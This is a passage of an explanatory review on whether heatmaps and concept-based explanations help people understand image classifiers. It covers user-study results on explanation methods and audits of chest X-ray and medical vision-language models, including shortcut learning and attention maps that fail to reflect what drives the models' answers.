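|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
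| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Covering patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

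Heatmaps did best on the huskies and wolves, where the cue was the background. Once a map shows that the network relies on the ground behind the animal, anyone can see whether that ground is snow or grass. The improvement over no heatmap was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and covering patches.

On the leaves, all six heatmap methods scored above 1, but only gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. Gradients had been among the least useful maps for the huskies. Colin and colleagues suggest that the fine speckle of a gradient map suits veins and leaf margins, while Grad-CAM's coarse blobs suit a background. The best heatmap therefore depends on the size of the feature the network uses, which the user doesn't know in advance.

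The scores for leaves were small partly because the scale limited how high they could go. People without heatmaps already predicted the leaf network's output correctly about 75 per cent of the time, so even perfect prediction would have scored only about 1.3. The maximum for huskies was about 1.6.

No heatmap helped with the foxes. The scores ran from 0.90 to 1.00, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

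### Why the foxes were hard

Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the heatmaps that would explain the failure. Faithfulness, measured by the deletion test, did not explain it. Its relation to utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful maps for huskies and leaves came from methods that score best on this test. Map complexity, estimated from how well an image file of the map compresses, did not explain the failure either, although simpler maps were more useful in the husky task.

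A third measure did better. Colin and colleagues estimated how similar the regions that a heatmap highlighted for each of the two classes would look to a person. The more similar the regions, the less the heatmap helped, and similarity was high for all six methods on the foxes. Colin and colleagues concluded that heatmaps fail when the user needs to know what the network used as well as where it was.

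This fits the argument about the zebra's flank, but the evidence is a correlation across three tasks and six methods. The fox task also differed from the others in ways unrelated to similarity. The researchers chose the pair because the network often got it wrong, and its mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from fifteen pictures.

CRAFT is a better test of the explanation because it shows what the network responds to as well as where. If people failed on the foxes only because they lacked that information, CRAFT's concepts should have helped, but they did not. People who had seen CRAFT's concepts and maps correctly predicted the fox network's output 56.5, 50.6 and 49.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, while people who had seen only pictures and labels were right about 60 per cent of the time. ACE did worse still. Either these concepts do not capture the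 difference that matters to the network, or people need more than the missing content to understand its mistakes.

The concepts helped most with the huskies, where heatmaps had already helped. In the last two rounds, people with CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the biased network's output 97.3 and 95.5 per cent of the time. Concepts without maps scored 1.38, close to Grad-CAM's 1.34, so most of CRAFT's advantage over Grad-CAM came from combining content with location. On the leaves, CRAFT's 1.15 was barely above the 1.13 of plain gradients. Fel and colleagues took the heatmap scores from the earlier study, so the comparison is across separate groups of participants, and all four researchers from that study also worked on CRAFT.

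Fel and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise the concepts. They showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts five crops from pictures of one class, four of them from the same concept, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The experts were right in 70 per cent of cases and the non-experts in 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When CRAFT split a concept into sub-concepts, these figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, though the gain was significant only for the non-experts. People can thus see what CRAFT's crops have in common, but the fox task shows that this does not always enable them to predict what the network will do.

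### Examples as a baseline

Pictures with the model's labels are a kind of explanation, because a person who sees enough of them can work out some patterns in the model's behavior, as the participants without heatmaps did for the leaves. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared this simple method with explanations that show content.

In one study, researchers wrote a program that generates artificial pictures and can tie any single attribute to the label, so they knew which attributes mattered to the model. They asked 240 participants to identify those attributes. Participants who only compared various pictures and the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. Others saw counterfactual images, which the researchers made with an invertible neural network (one that can also run backwards, from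 activations to a picture). Overall, this group did about as well as the group that made the simple comparison, though the images helped them identify some attributes more accurately.

This result complicates the case against heatmaps, because content-based explanations are meant to name the relevant attribute. The experiment tested particular explanations on artificial pictures, so other explanations might still help, and CRAFT did beat examples alone on the huskies. But concepts also had only a small advantage over examples in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment with lists of concepts. If a study compares concepts only with heatmaps or with no explanation, the measured benefit of concepts may include what people could have learned from the example pictures.

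### Ideal heatmaps for developers

Defenders of heatmaps usually claim that heatmaps help developers, not the general public. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) therefore gave two tasks that developers do to 43 people with some machine learning experience.

One task used two networks trained to detect trains and buses. The first learned from correct labels. The second learned from a collection in which the pictures labelled as positive showed cars, vans or trucks, so it detected the wrong vehicles. Participants studied 32 pictures with both networks' outputs, then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures. In the other task, participants studied the correctly trained network and predicted whether its answer would change if part of a picture were blurred.

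Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others saw an "oracle", an artificial heatmap that Im and colleagues drew by simple rules to reveal as much of the answer as possible. In the blurring task, for instance, the oracle highlighted the vehicle when the network had detected one and areas scattered at random when it had not, because blurring would not change a negative answer. If even the oracle did not help participants, real heatmaps would be unlikely to.

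| Explanation | When participants saw it | Choosing the better network, per cent right | Predicting the effect of blur, per cent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle | Training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
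| Oracle | Training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people in each of the seven groups, the margin of error was around ten percentage points either way. Im and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect very small gains, and it was probably too small to detect moderate, useful ones as well. The result is a reason to doubt that heatmaps help developers greatly, but it is little evidence that they don't help at all.

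The participants' written descriptions show how heatmaps can distract. When asked how the network behaved under blur, 83 per cent of the people without explanations mentioned that a negative answer never changed. Only 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this, as did 33 per cent of those with the oracle. One person with Grad-CAM concluded that the problem was vehicles at too steep an angle. The oracle did better in the task with two networks, where 42 per cent of its users mentioned that one network responded to cars, against 17 per cent of people without explanations. However, the oracle's users did not choose the better network significantly more often.

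Im and colleagues suggest that people given a heatmap for each picture concentrate on reading that heatmap and overlook patterns across pictures. This would matter in practice because heatmap tools usually show one picture at a time.

### Noticing mistakes

A user who has to act on a classifier's output mainly needs to know whether it is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed TCAV, tested four kinds of explanation for this purpose in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual terms of the sum. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a picture with prototypes. ProtoTree does this with a decision tree, checking for one prototype at each branch.

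In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. On bird photographs they accepted most correct predictions, from 66 per cent with ProtoTree to 76 per cent with BagNet. But they also accepted most of the wrong ones:

| Explanation | Wrong predictions that people believed, per cent |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.2 |
| ProtoTree | 62.8 |
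| BagNet | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6 |

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The studies had no group without explanations because the researchers hid the species names, which would have left such a group with nothing to judge. The figures therefore show that the explanations failed to warn people, but not that people would have been more sceptical without them.

In the distinction task, participants saw the explanations for four candidate classes side by side, still without names, and had to pick the correct class, so they had to compare explanations instead of simply accepting one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM, people picked the correct class 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right about a bird, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6 and 32.0 per cent. The heatmaps were therefore of some use for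 confirming correct predictions but almost no use for finding the right answer after a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. BagNet by construction predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, but participants identified that class only 50.4 per cent of the time when the network was correct and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, apparently because the heatmaps for the leading classes look so similar. People can therefore fail to identify a network's prediction even from heatmaps that match its computation exactly.

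Prototypes were meant to solve this by showing what a part of the picture resembles. When the network was right, users picked the correct class 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant agreement with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had produced such mismatches by deliberately altering pictures, and these ratings show that they are also common on ordinary photographs.

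*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people answer unreliably when HIVE asks them to put fine-grained numbers on vague qualities. It also argues that HIVE departs from the way prototype models classify, because it sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because pilot participants found the complete explanations overwhelming. Colin and colleagues object to this simplification too, arguing that complexity is a property of an explanation and a fair comparison should not remove it.

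Despite these results, the participants liked explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. People may therefore accept lower accuracy in exchange for explanations that do little to help them catch errors.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether standard localisation measures could replace experiments with people. For Grad-CAM, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the map covered the object. Together with Colin and colleagues' result on the deletion test, this means that researchers cannot infer from the usual automatic scores that a heatmap will help anybody.

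### Learning about birds

Content-based explanations have had their clearest success over region-of-interest explanations in teaching. Pazzani and colleagues began with how experts explain pictures to each other. Bird guides and radiology journals use arrows and captions. An expert birdwatcher who identified a Bell's vireo on video circled its legs, bill and eye, but also described them, noting that the legs were thicker than a warbler's and that the eye had faint "spectacles" around it.

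In one study, 21 expert birdwatchers rated Grad-CAM heatmaps and labelled arrows like those in a guidebook on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating for emphasising the important areas was 7 for the arrows and 3 for the heatmaps. When the experts rated whether they would recommend the explanation, the medians were 6.5 for the arrows and 2 for the heatmaps. These ratings measure how well an explanation agrees with birdwatchers' knowledge, not how faithful it is to the network. Radiologists' ratings of heatmaps similarly measure agreement with medical knowledge.

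Their other experiment avoided that problem by leaving the network out. In it, 336 students who were not birdwatchers learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess, the students learned the right answer. One group also saw a photograph with labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features, another saw a heatmap over the same features, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand so that they would be as good as a heatmap can be. Each student continued until they got nine of the last ten photographs right.

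Students with heatmaps needed about as many attempts as students without any explanation, while students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer for every pair of species. The heatmaps marked the same features as the arrows, so the labels most likely explain the difference, although arrows are also more precise than coloured patches. A beginner who sees a highlighted head may not notice how far the black on a grebe's crown extends, and a few words are enough to point this out.

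The experiment therefore supports content-based explanations for teaching people to recognise birds. It doesn't show that they help people understand a classifier, because the experiment didn't involve one. The two aims can require different explanations. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs from different random starting points, and Grad-CAM highlighted a different field mark for each. Birdwatchers use both marks to identify the species, so a learner should hear about both, while an auditor needs to know which one a given network relies on.

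Their proposed test for explanations raises the same conflict. It is based on Turing's imitation game, and a program passes if people cannot tell its explanations from an expert's. Because the test measures plausibility, a program that relied on a shortcut could pass by giving an expert's reasons instead.

### Recognising and rating explanations

Most recent studies give people an easier task than predicting a model's behaviour. In the experiments by Elisha and colleagues, 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate concepts from the same class matched it. They also wrote a word or two for each concept they recognised, and the researchers measured how similar people's descriptions were. *FaCT* (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether each of 46 collections of pictures showed a single recognisable concept. These tasks, like Chiaburu and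 colleagues' small study of sparse-autoencoder features, measure whether people can understand a concept, not whether the model uses it.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a somewhat more demanding task for heatmaps. Its 200 participants, from 21 countries, looked at heatmaps on photographs that contained at least two objects. They didn't know which text prompt had produced the map, and they chose between two of the objects and "none of them". A correct choice shows that the map indicates its target clearly enough for a person to identify it, but not what property of the target the model used.

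Ratings are an even less direct measure of understanding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision and whether the maps made them trust it, but they had no way to check their understanding. In an early pilot study, *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) showed people only the region of a photograph that a person or LIME had identified as decisive, and asked them to name the object. The 15 people who returned the questionnaire named it 76 per cent of the time when the label being explained was correct and 19 per cent when it was wrong. They also trusted the human cut-outs more, rating them 3.8 out of 5 against 3.0 for LIME's.

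Researchers can even choose a heatmap by how well it agrees with people. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark one or two places that looked artificial in each of 52 generated pictures and to explain their choice. They compared the marks with the maps of 16 heatmap methods on four detectors of generated images. When a picture contained a person, participants mostly marked the face and hands. The maps agreed best with the marks on pictures without people. When the researchers kept only the marks justified by one kind of reason, such as faulty lighting or an impossible scene, the best match between a map and the marks was between 0.18 and 0.43, where 1 means an identical pattern.

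Poletti and colleagues treat the method with the best match as the most understandable, assuming that its developers have already shown that it is faithful. The tests on models with known behaviour contradict that assumption for several of the methods, including Grad-CAM, so the map with the best match may misrepresent the detector.

### What each task can show

The tasks in these experiments support different conclusions, and a good result in one is weak evidence for success in another.

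| Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output on new pictures | People learned a rule that fits the model's behaviour on such pictures | Whether the model uses the same rule |
| Name the attributes the model relies on | People found the cue that the researchers had planted | Whether they would find a cue in an ordinary model |
| Judge whether a prediction is right | The explanation helps people decide when to rely on the model | Whether it describes the model's reasons |
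| Learn to classify the pictures oneself | The explanation teaches the subject | Anything about a model |
| Recognise, match or rate an explanation | The explanation is clear or appealing | Whether it is true and whether it helps |

Predicting the model's output comes closest to testing whether people understand the model, but they can succeed with the wrong rule. Suppose a participant concludes that a snowy background determines whether the network outputs "husky" or "wolf", while the network actually responds to any large bright area. On ordinary husky and wolf photographs, the participant would predict nearly every output correctly and get a high utility score. Only a picture on which the two rules disagree, such as a wolf on pale sand, would reveal the mistake. Im and colleagues' blurring task helps a little, since participants had to predict the effect of a change to the picture, but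 blurring removes every property of a region at once. No participant in these experiments had to predict what the model would do if one named property changed and the rest of the picture stayed the same, which is the prediction a content-based explanation is supposed to make possible.

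## Audits of medical imaging models

A wrong prediction from a medical imaging model can lead a doctor to overlook a collapsed lung, and developers of medical software often present a heatmap as the reason for a prediction. Radiologists can mark where a disease appears on a scan, which gives auditors something to compare the heatmaps with. As a result, heatmaps have been audited more thoroughly for chest X-rays than for any other application.

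### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such classifiers in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. The rebuilt classifiers did very well on new X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

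Heatmaps suggested why: they highlighted the lungs in many cases, but also the edges of the image and the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters varies between hospitals, so it can reveal which collection an X-ray came from, and in these data the collection predicted the diagnosis. To test this idea, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected ones, and it altered the markers too. They also swapped markers between X-rays, which changed the classifiers' output.

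The heatmaps helped here because a letter in the corner, like the snow behind the wolves, is separate from the subject of the picture and easy to recognise.

*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. An expert graded 116 of the model's heatmaps and found 54.3 per cent acceptable, but 26.7 per cent missed the disease completely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices. Patients with such devices are often seriously ill, so the model may have learned to use the devices as a shortcut for judging urgency. Alternatively, the heatmaps may highlight the devices simply because metal is the brightest thing on an X-ray. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight a conspicuous watermark even when the network has no reason to use it. Erasing the leads from the X-rays and running the model again would help to show which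 explanation is right.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' marks

Most audits have measured how well heatmaps locate disease. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight heatmap methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They checked whether the maps found the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomised, and stayed similar after the network was retrained. Every method failed at least one test, and networks trained specifically to locate disease did better.

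In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) combined seven heatmap methods with three kinds of convolutional network, trained 30 networks for each combination, and tested them on ten findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than radiologists did, and the gap was largest for small findings with complex shapes. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, concluded that the maps "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*).

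*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps still located findings less accurately than radiologists did. It compared a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On 520 findings, the peak of the map fell inside the region that radiologists had marked 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for ViT-B/16. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point hit the region 88.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the networks' results, in per cent, on all the findings that radiologists had marked in X-rays from three sources.

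| Network | NIH, United States (where the training data came from) | Stanford, United States | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 48.7 | 54.1 | 32.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 22.4 |

DenseNet-121 reached 96.4 per cent for an enlarged heart on the NIH X-rays, but this finding is easy to localise because the heart is large and always in much the same place. Qiu found that a fixed box did perfectly on it. *XBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for seven CLIP-style models, which localised large, well-defined findings reasonably well and small or diffuse ones much worse.

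Some developers reject the localisation test. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that overlap is the wrong measure because a model can attend to the correct part of the anatomy without tracing a lesion's exact boundary. Localisation does differ from faithfulness, and radiologists can disagree about the boundaries. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two radiologists checked boxes that earlier radiologists had drawn on X-rays. Of 15 boxes around a pneumothorax, one radiologist accepted 13 and the other 7. But a developer who rejects the localisation test still needs other evidence that the highlighted regions affected the answer.

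*CheXthought* (2026) tried to teach a model to look where doctors look by including in its training data the places that radiologists had attended to. On 300 new X-rays, the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention fell from 0.083 without this training to −0.004 with it.

### Does attention mark the evidence?

Many of the newest medical systems are vision-language models, and their heatmaps usually come from *attention*. The model cuts an X-ray into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, an *image token*. In every layer, it computes weights that determine how much information each word of the text draws from each token. Colouring the patches by these weights produces a heatmap with almost no extra computation. A patch with a large weight may not have affected the answer, because later layers may not use its information.

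In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models by covering image patches and asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed an enlarged heart. They mainly studied MedGemma, an open medical model, in its original form and in two versions trained further to answer more consistently when a question was reworded. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD, which is specialised in chest X-rays. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps served as controls.

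The audit first examined localisation. On 637 X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the strongest attention of the original MedGemma covered the true boxes less (0.037) than boxes the researchers had shifted (0.042) or placed at random (0.048 and 0.052). On 643 cases with exact outlines of the disease, no heatmap method put more than 22 per cent of its total inside the outline for any vision-language model.

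One of the control classifiers also fell below that 22 per cent ceiling, with only 20.9 per cent of its map inside the correct outlines. When a lesion is small, a map can easily spill over its outline. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the classifiers as passing because the classifiers' maps matched the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled ones. MedGemma's attention also matched the correct outlines somewhat better than shuffled ones, so this test separates the two kinds of model less sharply than the 22 per cent figure suggests.

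The causal test is more informative. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, covered each patch in turn with a uniform grey, and recorded how much the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then compared this causal map with the attention map, patch by patch. The table gives the rank correlation between the two maps and the share of each inside the radiologist's box.

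| Model | Correlation of attention with causal importance | Attention inside the box, per cent | Causal importance inside the box, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.050 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the patches that received more attention tended to matter slightly less. As the last two columns show, someone who looked only at attention would underestimate how much MedGemma used the marked region and greatly overestimate how much Qwen3-VL did.

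LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it hardly used the X-rays. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so covering patches changed almost nothing. Its two maps therefore agree about a very weak signal. A model can also become more consistent by relying less on the patient's scan. Among the retrained versions of MedGemma, the one that was most consistent across rewordings had the most negative correlation and could answer up to 77.9 per cent of questions the same way without the image.

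Other methods besides attention also failed. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied five of them to MedGemma and compared the results with the absolute size of each patch's effect. Integrated Gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28. RISE, which covers many random regions at once, had a correlation of about 0.01 because the models barely responded to random masks.

These correlations are small, but the test may be partly responsible. Covering one patch has little effect when the evidence extends over dozens, as it does for an enlarged heart, because the remaining patches still show it. The grid is also so coarse that a patch can be larger than the lesion inside it, and for Qwen3-VL the researchers had to use an even coarser grid of 8 by 8. They tried other ways of filling the patches, and none produced a positive correlation. But they don't report the correlation for the two classifiers,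 so there is no baseline for what a good heatmap would score on this test. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of masking patches in ordinary photographs, they found a correlation of only 0.254.

The negative correlation did not hold up elsewhere either. On 300 questions about X-rays from a Vietnamese collection, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were between +0.05 and +0.06. The safest reading is that attention has almost no relation to what drives these models' answers, rather than an inverse one, so it cannot serve as an explanation of them.

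A model may use the right region even when its heatmaps are useless. CheXagent, another model specialized for X-rays, does not give access to its attention, so the researchers covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. The difference was negligible on the first collection (0.038) but large on the Vietnamese one (0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur). CheXagent depended on the marked anatomy in one collection and not detectably in the other, and an auditor could learn this only by covering the anatomy in both.

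### The average patient

A heatmap can highlight the correct region even if the model didn't use the patient's scan to find it, because some abnormalities occur in predictable places. For example, fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, and an enlarged heart is in the same place as a normal one. Once a model has predicted one of these conditions, its heatmap could highlight the usual location.

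In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma and two versions of LLaVA) with radiologists' marks on three public X-ray collections. As a baseline, they used average-anatomy templates, which mark where a disease usually occurs and ignore the individual X-ray. The Russian article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") reports that the models did no better than the templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located findings in a way that depended on the image only in atypical cases, where the finding was far from its usual position.

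According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, localisation became worse when the researchers withheld the diagnosis from the models. The researchers suspect that the models diagnose first and place the heatmap afterwards. If so, the heatmap is a consequence of the diagnosis and cannot serve as evidence for it.

The team also showed 124 cases to two radiologists. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap with the marked regions, but the radiologists rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that doctors also want to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map may be more useful than a tight one. That preference is reasonable, but neither the ratings nor the overlap scores measure what information the model used.

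The template also weakens a common argument for attention maps, which is that they change with the question. Harrison.ai's report on its radiology model notes that questions about pneumothorax and rib fractures produce different maps of the same X-ray, each highlighting the relevant anatomy. Templates for the two findings would differ in the same way, because everyone's ribs are in a different place from the edges of their lungs.

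General-purpose models often mislocate findings on X-rays. *Beyond Diagnosis* tested whether models could give the coordinates of nine kinds of finding on a grid laid over the image. GPT-5 was right 49.7 per cent of the time, GPT-4 39.1 per cent and MedGemma 17.7 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent for a convolutional network trained for the task and 80.1 per cent for radiologists. GPT-5's answers were mostly in anatomically plausible regions but were not precise. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed location but struggled with those whose location varies from patient to patient.

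Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, compared medical images with everyday photographs. With three doctors, they built a set of about 28,000 questions, each tied to a box on a medical image, and computed for eight medical models

attention ratio = (attention inside the box) / (attention a uniform map would put there)

A box's ratio is its share of the attention divided by its share of the image's area, so a ratio of 1 means that the box got no special attention. All eight models had lower ratios on medical images than on photographs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on irrelevant regions, but this assumes that attention shows reliance. Sadanandan and Behzadan's results with covered patches cast doubt on that assumption. Liu and colleagues chose to measure attention partly because covering regions would have required many more runs of each model.

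Liu and colleagues blocked the models' attention to patches that a few selected parts of the network had treated as unimportant, and the models' answers improved on six sets of medical questions. Attention therefore has some influence on the output, but an unaltered model's attention map need not show which patches decided a particular answer.

### Descriptions of scans that were never there

Vision-language models can also explain a diagnosis in words. Unlike a heatmap, a sentence such as "there is a visible pleural line" (the edge of a collapsed lung) describes a property of the image. A doctor can look for that line on the X-ray, but the sentence doesn't guarantee that the model found it there.

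*MIRAGE* (2026) tested how models respond when the entire image is missing. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Mohammad Asadi of Stanford University and colleagues gave 12 models requests such as identifying the tissue on a microscope slide, sometimes with the slide and sometimes without it. When there was no image, some answers pointed this out, but most described an image that did not exist and then answered the question. This happened with every model and in all 20 fields tested, from satellite pictures to birds. The effect was strongest in medicine, where the invented findings leaned towards conditions that need urgent care. The models also scored well on standard tests without the images.

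The experiment shows that a detailed, confident description is no evidence that a model used a scan, since the same models produce such descriptions from the question alone. It does not show that a model ignores a scan when it has one. Asadi warns that in practice an image file may be corrupt or missing without anybody noticing.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested nine systems with the X-ray present and found that three ignored it, one was unstable, and five used it only for some findings. A text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8 per cent of 80 questions correctly, an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's, so the test is evidently a poor measure of the ability to read X-rays.

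In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout rebuilt LLaVA-RAD and found that it wrote reports about as well when they merged all the image tokens into one. The single token may still carry some information about position, but an attention heatmap over it would be one uniform square. This suggests that a doctor can learn little about this model from the original heatmap.

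A model can give specific-sounding reasons for an answer that never changes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the same X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax. MedGemma and one other model found it and described the pleural line. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT said there was none, explaining that the lungs were fully inflated or that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. Neither of these two models found a pneumothorax in any of the 432 X-rays that showed one, so they gave the same answer whatever the X-ray looked like, even though their reasons read like observations about this patient.

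### Edited scans

Editing a medical image can test the visual property itself. *Using Generative AI to Investigate Medical Imagery Models and Datasets* (Lang, Traynis and colleagues, 2024) does this with StylEx, the generator that changes one visible attribute at a time. The study covers eight prediction tasks on photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye, and chest X-rays. For each task, a panel of experts from several disciplines discussed the most influential attributes and why they might matter.

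Many attributes were familiar, such as types of cataract or an enlarged heart, but others were not signs of disease. Underexposure in chest X-rays raised the classifier's score for "abnormal", and eye make-up raised the score for a low level of haemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen.

Doctors check for anaemia by looking for paleness in the lining of the lower eyelid, so a heatmap that highlighted the edge of the eyelid would have seemed medically sound. Only an edit that adds or removes eyeliner shows that the make-up affected the model's prediction. Heatmaps are also poorly suited to showing the effect of exposure, because it is a property of the whole X-ray and there is no particular place to mark.

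The experts could name these attributes and propose reasons for them. For example, women have lower haemoglobin than men on average and wear eye make-up more often, which would be enough to link make-up to low haemoglobin. The experts could not confirm this explanation from the pictures, and Lang and colleagues present the method as a source of hypotheses rather than a test of causes in the patients. The classifier also picked up differences between men's and women's retinas that doctors had not known about, and the experts could not say whether these were biological or an accident of the data.

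DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it (*Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers by Leveraging Generative AI and the Expertise of Physicians*). A generative model altered photographs to move a classifier's output towards "benign" or "malignant", and dermatologists described how the versions differed. The classifiers used some features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

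Here too, physicians supplied the content of the explanations, because a program can produce two versions of a mole image but a dermatologist has to recognise that the pigment network has changed and that the change matters medically.

Even a dermatologist cannot tell from the edits whether a response to colour balance is a fault. The classifier may be using colour balance as a shortcut, for instance because a clinic that treats more melanomas has a camera that produces warmer pictures. Or it may be correcting for the lighting to judge the colour of the mole, as the suppressor variables described by Wilming and colleagues cancel noise. Changing only the colour balance of a picture would change the output in both cases. Photographing the same moles under different lamps would be a better test, since a classifier that corrects properly would give the same answer each time.

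### Validate or explain?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object, like Rudin, that a heatmap does not show what the model used at the place it marks. A doctor looking at a highlighted lung has to guess, and people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults. For decisions about individual patients, they prefer thorough validation, meaning tests of the system's accuracy on varied patients at several hospitals.

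They also distinguish explaining an answer from justifying it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a model reached an answer would not establish that the answer is right, so a doctor would still not know whether to accept it. The same argument applies to content-based explanations. A doctor who learns that a classifier used the pattern of pigment still needs to know how often that pattern leads to a wrong answer.

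Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's computation. They argue that patients trust human experts even though the experts' stated reasons often differ from the process that produced their judgement. They add that scientific models can give understanding even though they are literally false.

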